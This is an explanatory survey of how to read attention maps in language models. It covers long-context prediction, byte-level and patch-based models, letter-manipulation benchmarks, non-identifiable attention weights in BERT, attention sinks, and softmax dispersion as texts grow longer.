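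Overall perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context. Sun and colleagues then shuffled the more distant tokens or replaced them with text from another book. Neither change had a notable effect overall as long as the nearest 2,000 tokens were intact, and shuffling made the predictions slightly better. They had checked that some of the model's heads attend to text more than 5,000 tokens back, but on most tokens this made almost no difference to the predictions.

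The exceptions were mostly cases of copying. About a tenth of the tokens Sun and colleagues tested had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and predictions for these kept improving as the context grew to the full 8,192 tokens. Deleting the earlier occurrences made the predictions worse. In one novel, the model had to predict the number in "Chapter V". When they changed the previous heading, 2,300 tokens back, from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on that token rose by more than 10. A map of the relevant head might show this link, but the head's span would not reveal it.

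These results don't contradict the long spans on text8, because they are measured in tokens and the text8 spans are measured in characters. At four to five characters per token, 2,000 tokens is 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The Routing Transformer therefore stopped improving at about the maximum span that Sukhbaatar and colleagues allowed.

Newer models still make most of their predictions from nearby text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took predictions that three models made correctly and confidently in documents of up to 7,000 tokens, then hid all but the most recent text. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough. This probably understates the need for context, since it excludes incorrect and low-confidence predictions. The models needed more text when the probabilities of all the likely next tokens had to stay about the same.

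Even so, average predictions keep improving over long distances. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured four models in bits per character and found slow gains on web text out to about 10,000 characters, with no plateau in sight. On poetry, the gains seemed to stop. As they trained a model of their own, its performance settled quickly with short contexts but improved much more slowly with long ones. Limited training data, only 90 million characters of text8, may partly explain why Al-Rfou and colleagues' model gained nothing beyond 512 characters.

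In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much more a model gains from earlier text in its proper order than from the same words scrambled. In ten collections of text from six language families, this advantage fell roughly in proportion to 1/distance and was still measurable near 1,000 tokens. Scrambling also affected the nearby words, so part of the advantage may come from intact nearby text that helps the model use distant words. *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2021) summarises experiments in which O'Connor and Andreas found that distant text helps mainly through its content words and their local order, and much less through sentence order.

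If the advantage falls as 1/distance, the 900 tokens between 100 and 1,000 positions back contribute about as much in total as the 90 tokens between 10 and 100, so each contributes about a tenth as much. A copied name or chapter number may produce a bright distant cell, but much of the remaining benefit probably comes from many small contributions that no single cell would show.

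## Copying text in a model that reads bytes

Copying is a convenient case for reading attention because the reader knows in advance which part of the source each output byte should come from. In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), researchers in Shanghai gave a byte-level model short phrases to copy and averaged its attention into one small map per layer. In the middle layers, the model repeatedly attended to a few source positions near the ends of words. This suggests that it had combined the bytes into something like words, but the researchers did not directly test whether copying depends on those positions.

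### Ten phrases and one map per layer

The model, BYTE-1B, has about a billion parameters and 28 layers, and it keeps one vector per byte throughout. Seven of the layers use softmax attention. The other 21 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent and have no attention map. Each attention layer has 14 heads, so the model produces 98 attention maps for any text.

The prompt contains an instruction to copy a string, the string, the words "now copy it:" and the string again. Because the copy is already there, the model doesn't have to generate anything and processes the whole prompt in one pass. The researchers look at where each position attends while predicting the next byte of the copy.

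The experiment used ten six-word English phrases, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". Every word has five letters, so the word boundaries fall in the same places in all ten phrases and averaging the maps doesn't blur them. Each phrase is 35 bytes with spaces and 30 without, and the main maps use the version without spaces.

Testing ten phrases, each in a prompt of about 100 bytes, produces more than five million backward-looking attention weights across 98 heads. The researchers kept only the rows that predict a byte of the copy and the columns for the source phrase and the position just before it. They averaged these weights over the ten phrases and all the heads in a layer, then divided each row by its sum. This leaves 30 rows and 31 columns per layer, or 930 cells, few enough for a person to read easily.

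Dividing the source weights in each row by their sum hides how much attention the source received. Suppose a row gives 0.03 to the last letter of a word, 0.01 to each of two other source bytes, and 0.95 to the instruction. After the division, the last letter has a weight of 0.6 and looks dominant. A row that originally gave the three bytes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would look the same. Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. If seven heads in a layer follow single letters and seven attend to word endings, the average mixes the two patterns.

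If the model copied one byte at a time, the map would have a bright diagonal, with each row's brightest cell one column further right than in the row above. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that work this way in token models. These induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Attention heatmaps for BYTE-1B's middle layers have bright columns because the model's attention stayed on the same source positions, close to the word boundaries, while it copied several bytes in a row. The researchers don't report what share of the attention weight these positions received.

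These strings had no spaces, so separators can't explain the pattern, although separators received the most attention weight in the Finnish translation model. The local pattern in layer 24 also persisted when the researchers separated the words with spaces, vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and".

### Whether the bright columns are words

The model's design gives it some help in grouping bytes. To each byte's input vector, it adds a looked-up vector for each of the last five, six, seven and eight bytes. In "quietbirds", the five-byte lookup at the "t" covers exactly "quiet", while at the next letter it covers "uietb". So at the last letter of each test word, the input already contains a vector for the whole word (some strings share a vector because the table is limited). This could make word endings useful to attend to before any layer has grouped the bytes. The researchers trained models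 without these lookups to compare prediction scores, but they report no copying maps for those models. Words of different lengths would also have made a better test.

Another possibility is that BYTE-1B, like ByT5 when translating, can predict the middle of a word with little information from the source. On ordinary text, BYTE-1B predicts 57% of bytes with a loss of less than 0.1 bits each, and the bytes that are hard to predict are mostly near the boundaries between groups. Attention may therefore stay where it was because predicting the next few letters requires nothing new.

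One could test whether copying depends on the bright positions by blocking attention to them, or removing the heads responsible, and checking whether the copy goes wrong. The study includes no such ablation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports such ablations for ordinary token models and identifies two kinds of heads. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads attend to the next token, "window", while word-copying heads attend to the last token of the word, "ane".

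Feucht and colleagues identified the heads that copy whole words by their effects rather than by their attention. They took one head's output from a prompt with repeated text and inserted it into a prompt where the earlier occurrence was missing. If this raised the probability of a word's *second* token, the head was probably carrying the whole word. In Llama-2-7b, this increase had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the end of the word. For token-copying heads, the correlation between effect and attention to the next token was 0.63. Attention was a useful but imperfect guide to what a head did, even after they multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector, which reduces the apparent importance of attention sinks. The BYTE-1B maps use the raw weights.

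They then replaced the heads' outputs with averages from unrelated text. Removing the word-copying heads this way made Llama-2-7b worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy. Without the token-copying heads, it failed to copy nonsense but still copied English words. When they removed 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to copy a whole sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

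BYTE-1B's bright columns appear to come from word-copying heads, and the same tests could check this. If they do, removing the heads that attend to word endings should barely affect how well the model copies random letters. But even Llama-2-7b could still copy English after losing either kind of head, so a bright column can mark a mechanism that the model uses but doesn't need.

### Running the later layers on averaged bytes

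The researchers tested a related idea, that some layers can work with one vector per group of bytes. They used a smaller byte model with 200 million parameters to measure how hard each byte in a prompt was to predict. Each byte in the hardest quarter started a new group, so groups averaged about four bytes. Without retraining BYTE-1B, the researchers averaged the vectors within each group just before a chosen range of its layers, ran those layers on the shorter sequence, and added the resulting changes back to the byte vectors.

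A prompt of 200 bytes becomes 50 groups, so a full attention map in these layers shrinks from 40,000 cells to 2,500. When the range covered layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the model, scores stayed close to normal on tests including general knowledge, questions about images, and CUTE, a set of spelling and word-manipulation tasks. Scores fell more when the range began before about layer 17.

The later layers can evidently do without a separate vector for each byte of the prompt. This makes it more plausible that word-like information is available by then, but it doesn't establish what the copying maps mean, for several reasons:

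- The group boundaries came from the smaller model's prediction errors, so the experiment doesn't test the positions that were bright in the maps.
- If the attention layers are evenly spaced, the range from 21 to 27 contains only one of them, layer 24. Most of what the researchers compressed was recurrent.
- The bytes that the model wrote in its answers stayed separate, as did every byte in the other 21 layers.

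The researchers ran the same experiment on a subword model, and its scores fell for almost every range of layers. They concluded that tolerance for grouping is a property of the byte model. But their subword tokens average 4.6 bytes, so a group of four tokens covers about 18 bytes of text, compared with four bytes in BYTE-1B. The subword model may have done worse partly because it lost more detail. A comparison with randomly placed boundaries would have shown whether BYTE-1B needs groups that follow the text.

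### Separate maps for bytes and patches

Hierarchical byte models are designed to group neighbouring bytes into patches. They run most of their layers on the patches, then expand the result back into bytes. This saves a lot of computation because the largest part of the model processes a sequence several times shorter than the original bytes.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, start a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, as judged by a small separate model. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is a patch by itself and the rest of the name is another. The model then processes the text in three stages:

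1. In the encoder, each byte attends to nearby earlier bytes, within a window of 512. Each patch then attends to its own bytes and collects their information into a patch vector.
2. In the global model, which does most of the work, patches attend to earlier patches.
3. In the decoder, bytes attend to patch vectors and to nearby bytes, and the model predicts the next byte.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether an "e" affected a byte 1,500 positions later. In a byte-level Transformer with full attention, every head's map has a cell for that pair. In this model no map does, because the two bytes are too far apart for the attention window and the global model attends only to patches. The reader has to trace the effect from the "e" to its patch, from that patch to a later one, and from the later patch to the output byte.

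In the last step, a byte in the decoder usually has only one patch output to attend to. As Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, this is the output for the previous patch, or for the byte's own patch if it is the patch's last byte. A bright cell in this step's attention map therefore reflects the model's design and doesn't show which distant text mattered.

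One could roughly estimate how much the "e" contributes to the later patch by multiplying the weights along the path. If the "e" gets 0.25 of its patch's attention and the later patch gives that patch 0.2, the product is 0.05. This leaves out the values and everything that happens between the maps. The "e" may also have influenced neighbouring bytes in the encoder, and through them the next patch.

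But the separate maps are much smaller. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026), a text of 2,048 bytes becomes 512 four-byte patches, and each byte in the decoder attends within a window of 64 bytes. A backward-looking map of all the bytes would have 2.1 million cells, while the patch map and the decoder's byte map have about 130,000 each.

Some designs have no attention map over bytes because they process the bytes with recurrent layers. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces one called H-Net, which learns its own boundaries by comparing the vectors of adjacent bytes and starting a new patch where they differ enough. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which an existing token model is converted into a byte model by training it to place boundaries where the tokenizer would.

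| Model | Where a new patch starts | Attention between bytes | Attention between patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYTE-1B | No patches | In 7 of 28 layers | None |
| Byte Latent Transformer | Where the next byte is hard to predict | Within 512 bytes | Yes |
| *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* | Every four bytes | Within 64 bytes | Yes |
| H-Net, basic version | Where adjacent vectors differ | None | Yes |
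| Bolmo | Where a subword token would start | None | Yes |

Some patches are also easier to label than others. At the start of training, Bolmo's patch boundaries match the tokenizer's more than 99% of the time, so its patch maps have nearly the same rows and columns as the original token model's maps. Patches of exactly four bytes are harder to label because they cut through words, as the fixed segments used for Finnish do.

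Patch boundaries in the Byte Latent Transformer depend on context. Pagnoni and colleagues found that patches get longer in repetitive text, because repeated content is easier to predict. In a copying prompt, the second phrase would probably have fewer patches than the first. Even perfect copying might then give no clear diagonal in the attention map, because the patches in the two phrases wouldn't match.

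### What grouping costs on letter tasks

Hierarchical models see every byte but can still do poorly at manipulating letters. The Byte Latent Transformer scored 99.9% on CUTE's spelling task, but only 11.5% on swapping two letters in a word and 54.1% on average. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) investigated whether grouping bytes causes this weakness.

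Edman and Fraser trained small models with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters from scratch on a billion words of English. Each Transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position's vector separately. They could run either part on every byte or on only one position per word, using spaces to find the words. The first and last layers always worked on bytes.

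The models were tested on 12 CUTE tasks. Two are spelling a word out and joining spelled-out letters into a word. The other ten are checking for, inserting, deleting, substituting and swapping items, each done once with letters in a word and once with words in a sentence. For example, adding an "l" after every "t" in "little" gives "litltlle".

Before testing, the researchers trained each model further in two ways. The focused training used only CUTE examples, 500 per task. The mixed training, which is closer to how developers train general models, used ordinary text with 1% CUTE examples.

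| 12-layer model | Byte-level attention | Byte-level feed-forward | Focused training | Mixed training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bytes | 12 layers | 12 layers | 94.0 | 31.2 | 62.6 |
| Six word-level layers in the middle | 6 | 6 | 37.8 | 15.1 | 26.4 |
| Ten word-level layers in the middle | 2 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Same, but with byte-level attention | 12 | 2 | 64.0 | 23.9 | 44.0 |
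| Same, but with byte-level feed-forward | 2 | 12 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Subword | None | None | 35.5 | 23.1 | 29.3 |

With ten word-level layers, restoring byte-level attention raised the average from 0.1 to 44.0, while restoring the byte-level feed-forward part raised it only to 2.6. Edman and Fraser concluded that byte-level attention is the main reason pure byte models do better. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because they changed the attention and measured the result. However, they trained a new model for each design, so the result doesn't show which heads a trained model uses.

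The scores near zero probably exaggerate the difference. Two of the tasks are yes-or-no questions about whether a word or sentence contains something, so a model that always answered "yes" should get about half of them right. A model that scores 0.0 on every task after focused training hasn't learned to answer in the expected form, which is a more basic failure than failing to track letters.

The gap was smaller in models with 24 layers, about 400 million parameters and four billion words of training text. The pure byte model averaged 76.6%, and designs with 18 word-level layers averaged between 54.9% and 68.1%, depending on where those layers were. After focused training, these designs all scored above 91%, close to the byte model's 97.5%. Most of the difference came from mixed training, where the byte model scored 55.8% and the others between 17.8% and 44.3%. Grouping therefore made letter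 tasks harder, but not impossible, to learn alongside ordinary text.

Among the designs with 18 word-level layers, the best compromise alternated single byte-level layers with runs of word-level ones. It averaged 68.1, trained twice as fast as the pure byte model and used less than half the memory. No design had a clear advantage on general tests, which Edman and Fraser kept simple because the models were small.

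BYTE-1B also did very well on CUTE, scoring 99.6% after training on similar tasks, compared with 76.4% for the matching subword model. On swapping letters within words, BYTE-1B scored 99.6% and the subword model scored 9.6%. Only a quarter of BYTE-1B's layers use softmax attention, so a model evidently doesn't need byte-level attention in every layer for these tasks. BYTE-1B's recurrent layers also pass information from byte to byte, and may perform some of the functions that attention performs in Edman and Fraser's models.

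Token models aren't limited to whole words either. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps count characters. But a patch or token map may have only one column for "little", in which case it can't show whether the model found both "t"s, which have separate columns in a byte map.

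## BERT on inputs longer than 64 tokens

Each value in a BERT attention head contains 64 numbers. In a text of 500 tokens, the head computes 500 weights for each position and uses them to mix the 500 values into an output of 64 numbers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when a text has more tokens than a value has numbers, many different sets of weights give the same output. They also proposed a way to remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, and tried it on BERT with texts of up to 128 tokens.

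### Different weights with the same output

Suppose that a head's values are single numbers instead of vectors, and that a text has four tokens with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two very different rows of weights give the same result:

| Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

On a map, the first row would be an even grey and the second would have two bright cells, but the rest of the model receives 2.5 in both cases. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, so the weights in this example are not identifiable.

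The general argument goes as follows:

1. A head's output is AT. A is the attention map, and T has one row per token, which holds the token's value after the head has converted it to the width of the model's main vectors.
2. The values have only d_v entries, so the rank of T (the number of its rows that are independent of each other) is at most d_v. For BERT, d_v is 64.
3. A change to a row of weights has no effect if multiplying the change by T gives zero. With n tokens, there are at least n − d_v independent directions for such changes.
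4. The weights must still sum to 1, so the change must sum to zero. This is one more condition, which leaves at least n − d_v − 1 directions.
5. No weight may become negative. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. If nearly all the weight is on one token, the steps may have to be tiny.

In the example, n is 4 and d_v is 1, so there are three directions, or two if the weights must sum to 1. The step from the first row to the second is (0.15, −0.15, −0.15, 0.15). Its entries sum to zero, and it leaves the output unchanged.

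For a head with 64-entry values, splitting a text into characters can be enough to make its weights ambiguous:

| Text and unit | Tokens | Directions with no effect (at least) | If weights sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-word sentence, by word | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20-word sentence, by character | 120 | 56 | 55 |
| 500-word page, by word | 500 | 436 | 435 |
| 500-word page, by character | 3,000 | 2,936 | 2,935 |
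| Long text, by character | 8,192 | 8,128 | 8,127 |

Only combinations of weight changes that cancel each other out leave the output the same, so it would be wrong to treat 8,128 of the 8,192 weights as irrelevant. In the example with four tokens, moving 0.1 of the weight from the value 1 to the value 4 raises the output from 2.5 to 2.8. In a model that looks only backward, the argument applies separately to each row that covers more than 65 positions.

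### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into two perpendicular parts. One lies in the directions that have no effect, and they call the other effective attention. Multiplying effective attention by T gives the same output as the original weights.

Both rows in the example have the same effective attention, about (0.083, 0.167, 0.25, 0.333). These weights sum to 0.83 instead of 1, and in other cases some weights are negative, so a reader can't treat them as shares.

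Effective attention can also differ from the weights the head used. The first row gave all four tokens equal weight, but the effective attention on the fourth token is four times that on the first. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that would give the same output, so it depends only on the values and the output. Tokens with identical values therefore always get the same effective attention. In the first layer of a character-level model that uses position only to compute the scores, every "e" has the same value. Effective attention can't show which "e" the head attended to, because this made no difference to the output.

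Brunner and colleagues compared the two kinds of attention on passages from Wikipedia. They were identical below 64 tokens. Beyond that, their correlation fell as the passages got longer, up to 128 tokens, the longest length tested. At 128 tokens, half of all directions have no effect, and at 512, the most that BERT accepts, seven-eighths have no effect.

They also examined one head on a passage about the children of military families. Most of the raw attention was on nearby words and on two markers BERT adds to its input, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end of each segment. In the effective attention, the weight on the markers vanished, and the highest weight away from the diagonal linked the verb "make" to "them" (the children), 48 positions away. They warned against concluding much from one passage.

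### The peak on [SEP]

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2019 that heads in BERT's middle layers put much of their weight on [SEP], and that changing this weight had little effect on BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing useful to gather. When Brunner and colleagues averaged the effective attention over the same data, the peak on [SEP] disappeared, as did a peak on commas and periods in the last layers.

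Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, ran a larger test with BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks. A program sorted 1,000 attention maps per task by their visual pattern. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 27.9% of the raw maps were mainly vertical stripes, which usually mean that every token attends to the same marker, compared with 11.5% of the effective attention maps. Effective attention put less weight on [SEP] and punctuation in most tasks, and more on words such as nouns and verbs.

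Some of this drop is hard to explain. The two kinds of attention should be identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and many of the test texts were probably that short. In one dataset, where sentence pairs average 58 tokens, the share of striped maps still fell from 31.8% to 13.0%. The software may have padded every text to 128 tokens with blanks, which would create directions with no effect even in short texts.

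### Attention sinks

[SEP] in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, which *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines as a token that receives far more attention than its meaning or its contribution to the task would justify. A common explanation, which extends Clark and colleagues' suggestion for [SEP], is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to puts its weight on a token whose value vector adds little to the output.

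In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. Every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never updates it with information from other tokens. Su and colleagues cite a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. Sinks also form at periods and line breaks.

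If idle heads cause sinks, a head that can switch itself off shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with gates, which multiply a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. They trained models with 15 billion parameters and compared several kinds of gate:

| Gate | Average attention on the first token |
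|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each number in each head's output | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% |
| Same for every token | 36.4% |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

In one layer, the share of attention on the first token fell from 83% to 4%. The sink almost disappeared only when each head could bring its own output close to zero for a particular token. A gate that could at most halve the output barely reduced the sink. This is good evidence that most of the weight on the first token came from heads with little to add.

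Some current models include such a mechanism. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next as a model with gates, and GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash as models with a learned sink, an extra softmax entry that takes up weight without belonging to any token. The learned sink is only a partial solution. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that one absorbed most of the excess weight in some heads, but that the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design left it out.

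It is also unclear how well gates reduce attention sinks in very long texts. Kimi K3 combines gated attention with a context of a million tokens, but Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that nobody has published measurements of its sinks at that length. In their own experiments, gates did not reproduce the reduction that Qiu and colleagues had found, but changing what the model was trained to predict removed almost all of the sink. Their models had only about a million parameters, so these results may not apply to large ones.

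A sink can be essential to a model even if its value contributes nothing. Rizwan and colleagues describe earlier work on models that keep only recent tokens in memory. When the first few tokens dropped out, the models' predictions became drastically worse, and keeping four of them fixed this. A sink can keep a head's output small by taking most of its weight. For example, if a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink with a value of zero and 0.05 on each of two other tokens, removing the sink raises those two weights to 0.5 each and makes the head's output ten times as large.

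Some researchers doubt that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds information about the whole input and affects what the model generates. Sinks could be empty in some heads and not in others, so a bright first column alone doesn't show that a head is idle.

### How a sink misleads a reader

Readers can easily mistake a sink's bright column for the most important token. A sink also makes the rest of the map harder to read. If it receives 0.9 of the attention in a row and 100 other tokens share the remaining 0.1, their average weight is 0.001, and they all look the same on a colour scale from 0 to 1. This adds to the problem that weights generally shrink in long texts.

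Sinks also distort summary statistics such as a head's average attention distance. For the token at position 2,001, a weight of 0.467 on the first token adds 934 tokens to that average. A head that otherwise attends only to the previous word would look as if it depended on distant text.

A common remedy is to hide the sinks. *Opening the Black Box* (2023) describes removing BERT's special tokens from the maps and rescaling the other weights to make subtler patterns visible. These patterns may be real, but as with the copying maps of BYTE-1B, the rescaled map no longer shows how much weight the remaining tokens originally received.

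### Whether the alternative weights matter

For a given text, a model computes one definite set of weights, and anyone who can run the model can read them. The ambiguity that Brunner and colleagues proved arises in working backward from the output, because different weights can produce the same output. This still matters to someone reading a map, because a difference between two rows that give the same output can't have affected the prediction.

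The model adds the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so later layers don't receive each head's output separately. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) shows that no later linear step can recover one head's contribution from this sum alone.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that the head could never compute many of the alternative weights. A head gets its scores by multiplying queries by keys. If each query and key has 64 entries, the table of scores has a rank of at most 64, however long the text is. An alternative map should count only if softmax could produce it from such a table.

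To test this, they trained a small Transformer to classify film reviews and picked reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative maps that gave the same output and had proper weights. They worked backwards from each map to the scores it would require. Every table of scores had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of these maps.

Counting the unknowns also supports their objection. If the keys stay fixed, changing a row of weights requires changing its query, which has 64 adjustable entries. Keeping the output the same imposes up to 64 conditions, which generally leaves no room for gradual changes. But Bhardwaj and colleagues chose their alternative attention maps at random, and a random map is very unlikely to have low-rank scores even if suitable maps exist. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues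 had thought, but still not always unique.

They also built a version with 512-entry values, in which the weights remained unique for film reviews of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual size, it classified 87.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design. Larger values therefore didn't reduce accuracy, at least in a single-layer model.

This objection weakens the claim that a model could have behaved the same with a very different attention map, but it does not affect the case for effective attention. The part of the weights that Brunner and colleagues remove contributes nothing to the output, whether or not the head could have produced other weights.

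In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argued that weights are easiest to interpret as shares, which effective attention doesn't provide. Their "efficient attention" removes only parts that both have no effect on the output and sum to zero, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. In the four-token example, both rows become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Naim and Asher also try to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but their proof is wrong. With the same values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.682, 0.394, 0.106, −0.182). The method makes the weights sum to 1 but can make some of them negative. In their experiments, small classifiers made nearly the same predictions with the new weights as with the old ones. Because the method is designed to leave the head's output unchanged, this confirms that the calculation works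 but not that the new weights are a better explanation.

### Weighting by the length of the values

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler correction, which multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. That vector is the token's value converted to the model's full width. If [SEP] has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.06. A noun with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.2, more than three times as much.

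They applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, the same data Clark and colleagues used. [SEP] had large weights but short vectors, so its contribution was small. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP] and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. This supports the idea that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing. BERT also gave shorter vectors to common words in general, but not noticeably lower weights. In a German-to-English translation model, the corrected weights matched human word alignments better than the raw weights.

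Multiplying by vector length exposes a sink in texts of any length. Effective attention doesn't do this for short texts. In a 30-token sentence, it is normally identical to raw attention, so a sink looks just as important as before. Multiplying by vector length also takes less computation, because effective attention requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads on every text.

The two methods seem to give conflicting results for [CLS]. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributes little, while Sun and Marasović found that its effective attention is about as high as its raw attention. This may be because Sun and Marasović had trained BERT further on tasks where the answer is read from [CLS], while Kobayashi and colleagues used BERT as released. Brunner and colleagues also used BERT as released, and in their example the weight on [CLS] vanished.

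However, vector length doesn't capture direction. If a head gives equal weight to two tokens with opposite vectors, both appear to contribute strongly, but their contributions cancel and the head's output is zero. In a long text, hundreds of smaller contributions can partly cancel in the same way, so even the corrected weights don't show how much each token changed the result.

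## A model trained on 16 items and tested on many more

Even when a head picks out the right token, that token's weight shrinks as the text grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, demonstrated this dispersion in a model with one attention head. They trained it to find the largest item in sets of at most 16, then tested it on sets of up to 16,384. They also proved that the weights must shrink in any Transformer that meets certain conditions. The proof doesn't establish how long a text has to be before this matters, and measurements on trained language models are mixed.

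### Finding the largest item

Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. The model has to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. The items affect its answer only through the output of its single attention head, so the head needs to put nearly all its weight on one item. Training took 100,000 steps, each with 128 sets of 5 to 16 items.

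| Items in the set | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% |
| 256 | 81.3% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. On sets of 16, the attention map has a single bright column at the largest item. As the sets grow, the brightness spreads to the next-largest items until the weights are almost equal.

As the set grows, its two largest values also get much closer together on average. Among n random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the largest and the second largest is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. The best matches in a longer document might not be closer together, so these accuracies don't transfer directly to text.

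### Why every weight shrinks

Suppose that all n scores lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and that these limits stay the same however large n becomes. The proof takes four steps:

1. The weight of an item with score s is e^s divided by the sum of the same expression over all n items.
2. The numerator is at most e^M. Each of the n terms in the sum is at least e^m, so the sum is at least n × e^m.
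3. The weight is therefore at most e^(M − m)/n.
4. By the same reasoning with the limits swapped, the weight is at least e^−(M − m)/n.

The spread M − m is fixed, so every weight is of order 1/n and approaches zero as n grows.

To apply this to a Transformer, Veličković and colleagues had to show that its scores stay within fixed limits. They assumed that:

- the vocabulary is finite;
- the feed-forward parts are continuous, so a tiny change in the input can't make the output jump;
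- the head attends to the whole text and uses softmax with a temperature above zero. The temperature is a number that divides the scores, and at zero all the weight would go to the highest score.

A finite vocabulary has finitely many input vectors, which fit inside a bounded region. Continuous layers map this region to another bounded one, and attention only averages value vectors, so its output stays within the region they span. After any fixed number of layers, the queries, keys and attention scores therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text.

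The theorem does not apply to heads with a short window, because they spread their attention over at most a fixed number of tokens. It also does not apply to heads that use ALiBi, which encodes position by subtracting more from a token's score the further back the token is, so the scores have no lower limit.

Dispersion eventually causes errors in tasks like this one. If a set has one high-priority item and enough identical lower-priority items, the high-priority item's weight becomes too small for the computer's number format, and the head's output is the same as for a set without that item. The model then gives the same answer for both sets, which is wrong for one of them.

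### A lead of 10

Suppose one of n keys scores 10 above all the others, which are tied. Its weight is e^10/(e^10 + n − 1), where e^10 is about 22,026. To keep half the attention, a key needs a lead of ln(n − 1).

| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.999 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

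On a colour scale from 0 to 1 with 256 shades, a weight of 0.02 is only five or six shades above black, so few readers would notice it. A tool that draws only links with a weight above 0.1 would also hide this link from about 198,000 tokens, although the key's lead has not changed.

The ratio between two weights doesn't change with length, so the leading key always has 22,026 times the weight of each other key. The logarithm of a weight is its score minus a number shared by the whole row. On a logarithmic colour scale, adding tokens therefore darkens every existing cell in the row equally, and the differences between cells stay visible. Dividing each row by its largest weight also keeps the link bright but, as with the rescaled BYTE-1B maps, hides how little weight the link received.

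### How concentrated attention is in practice

The spread of a head's scores determines whether dispersion matters at a given length. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, but reached 14.8 and 32.7 in individual heads. A head with a spread of 5.7 can give one token at most 7% of its attention in a text of this length. A head with a spread of 14.8 could give one token half its attention in a text of more than two million tokens. For the head with a spread of 32.7, that length is over 100 trillion tokens, so the theorem has no practical effect on it.

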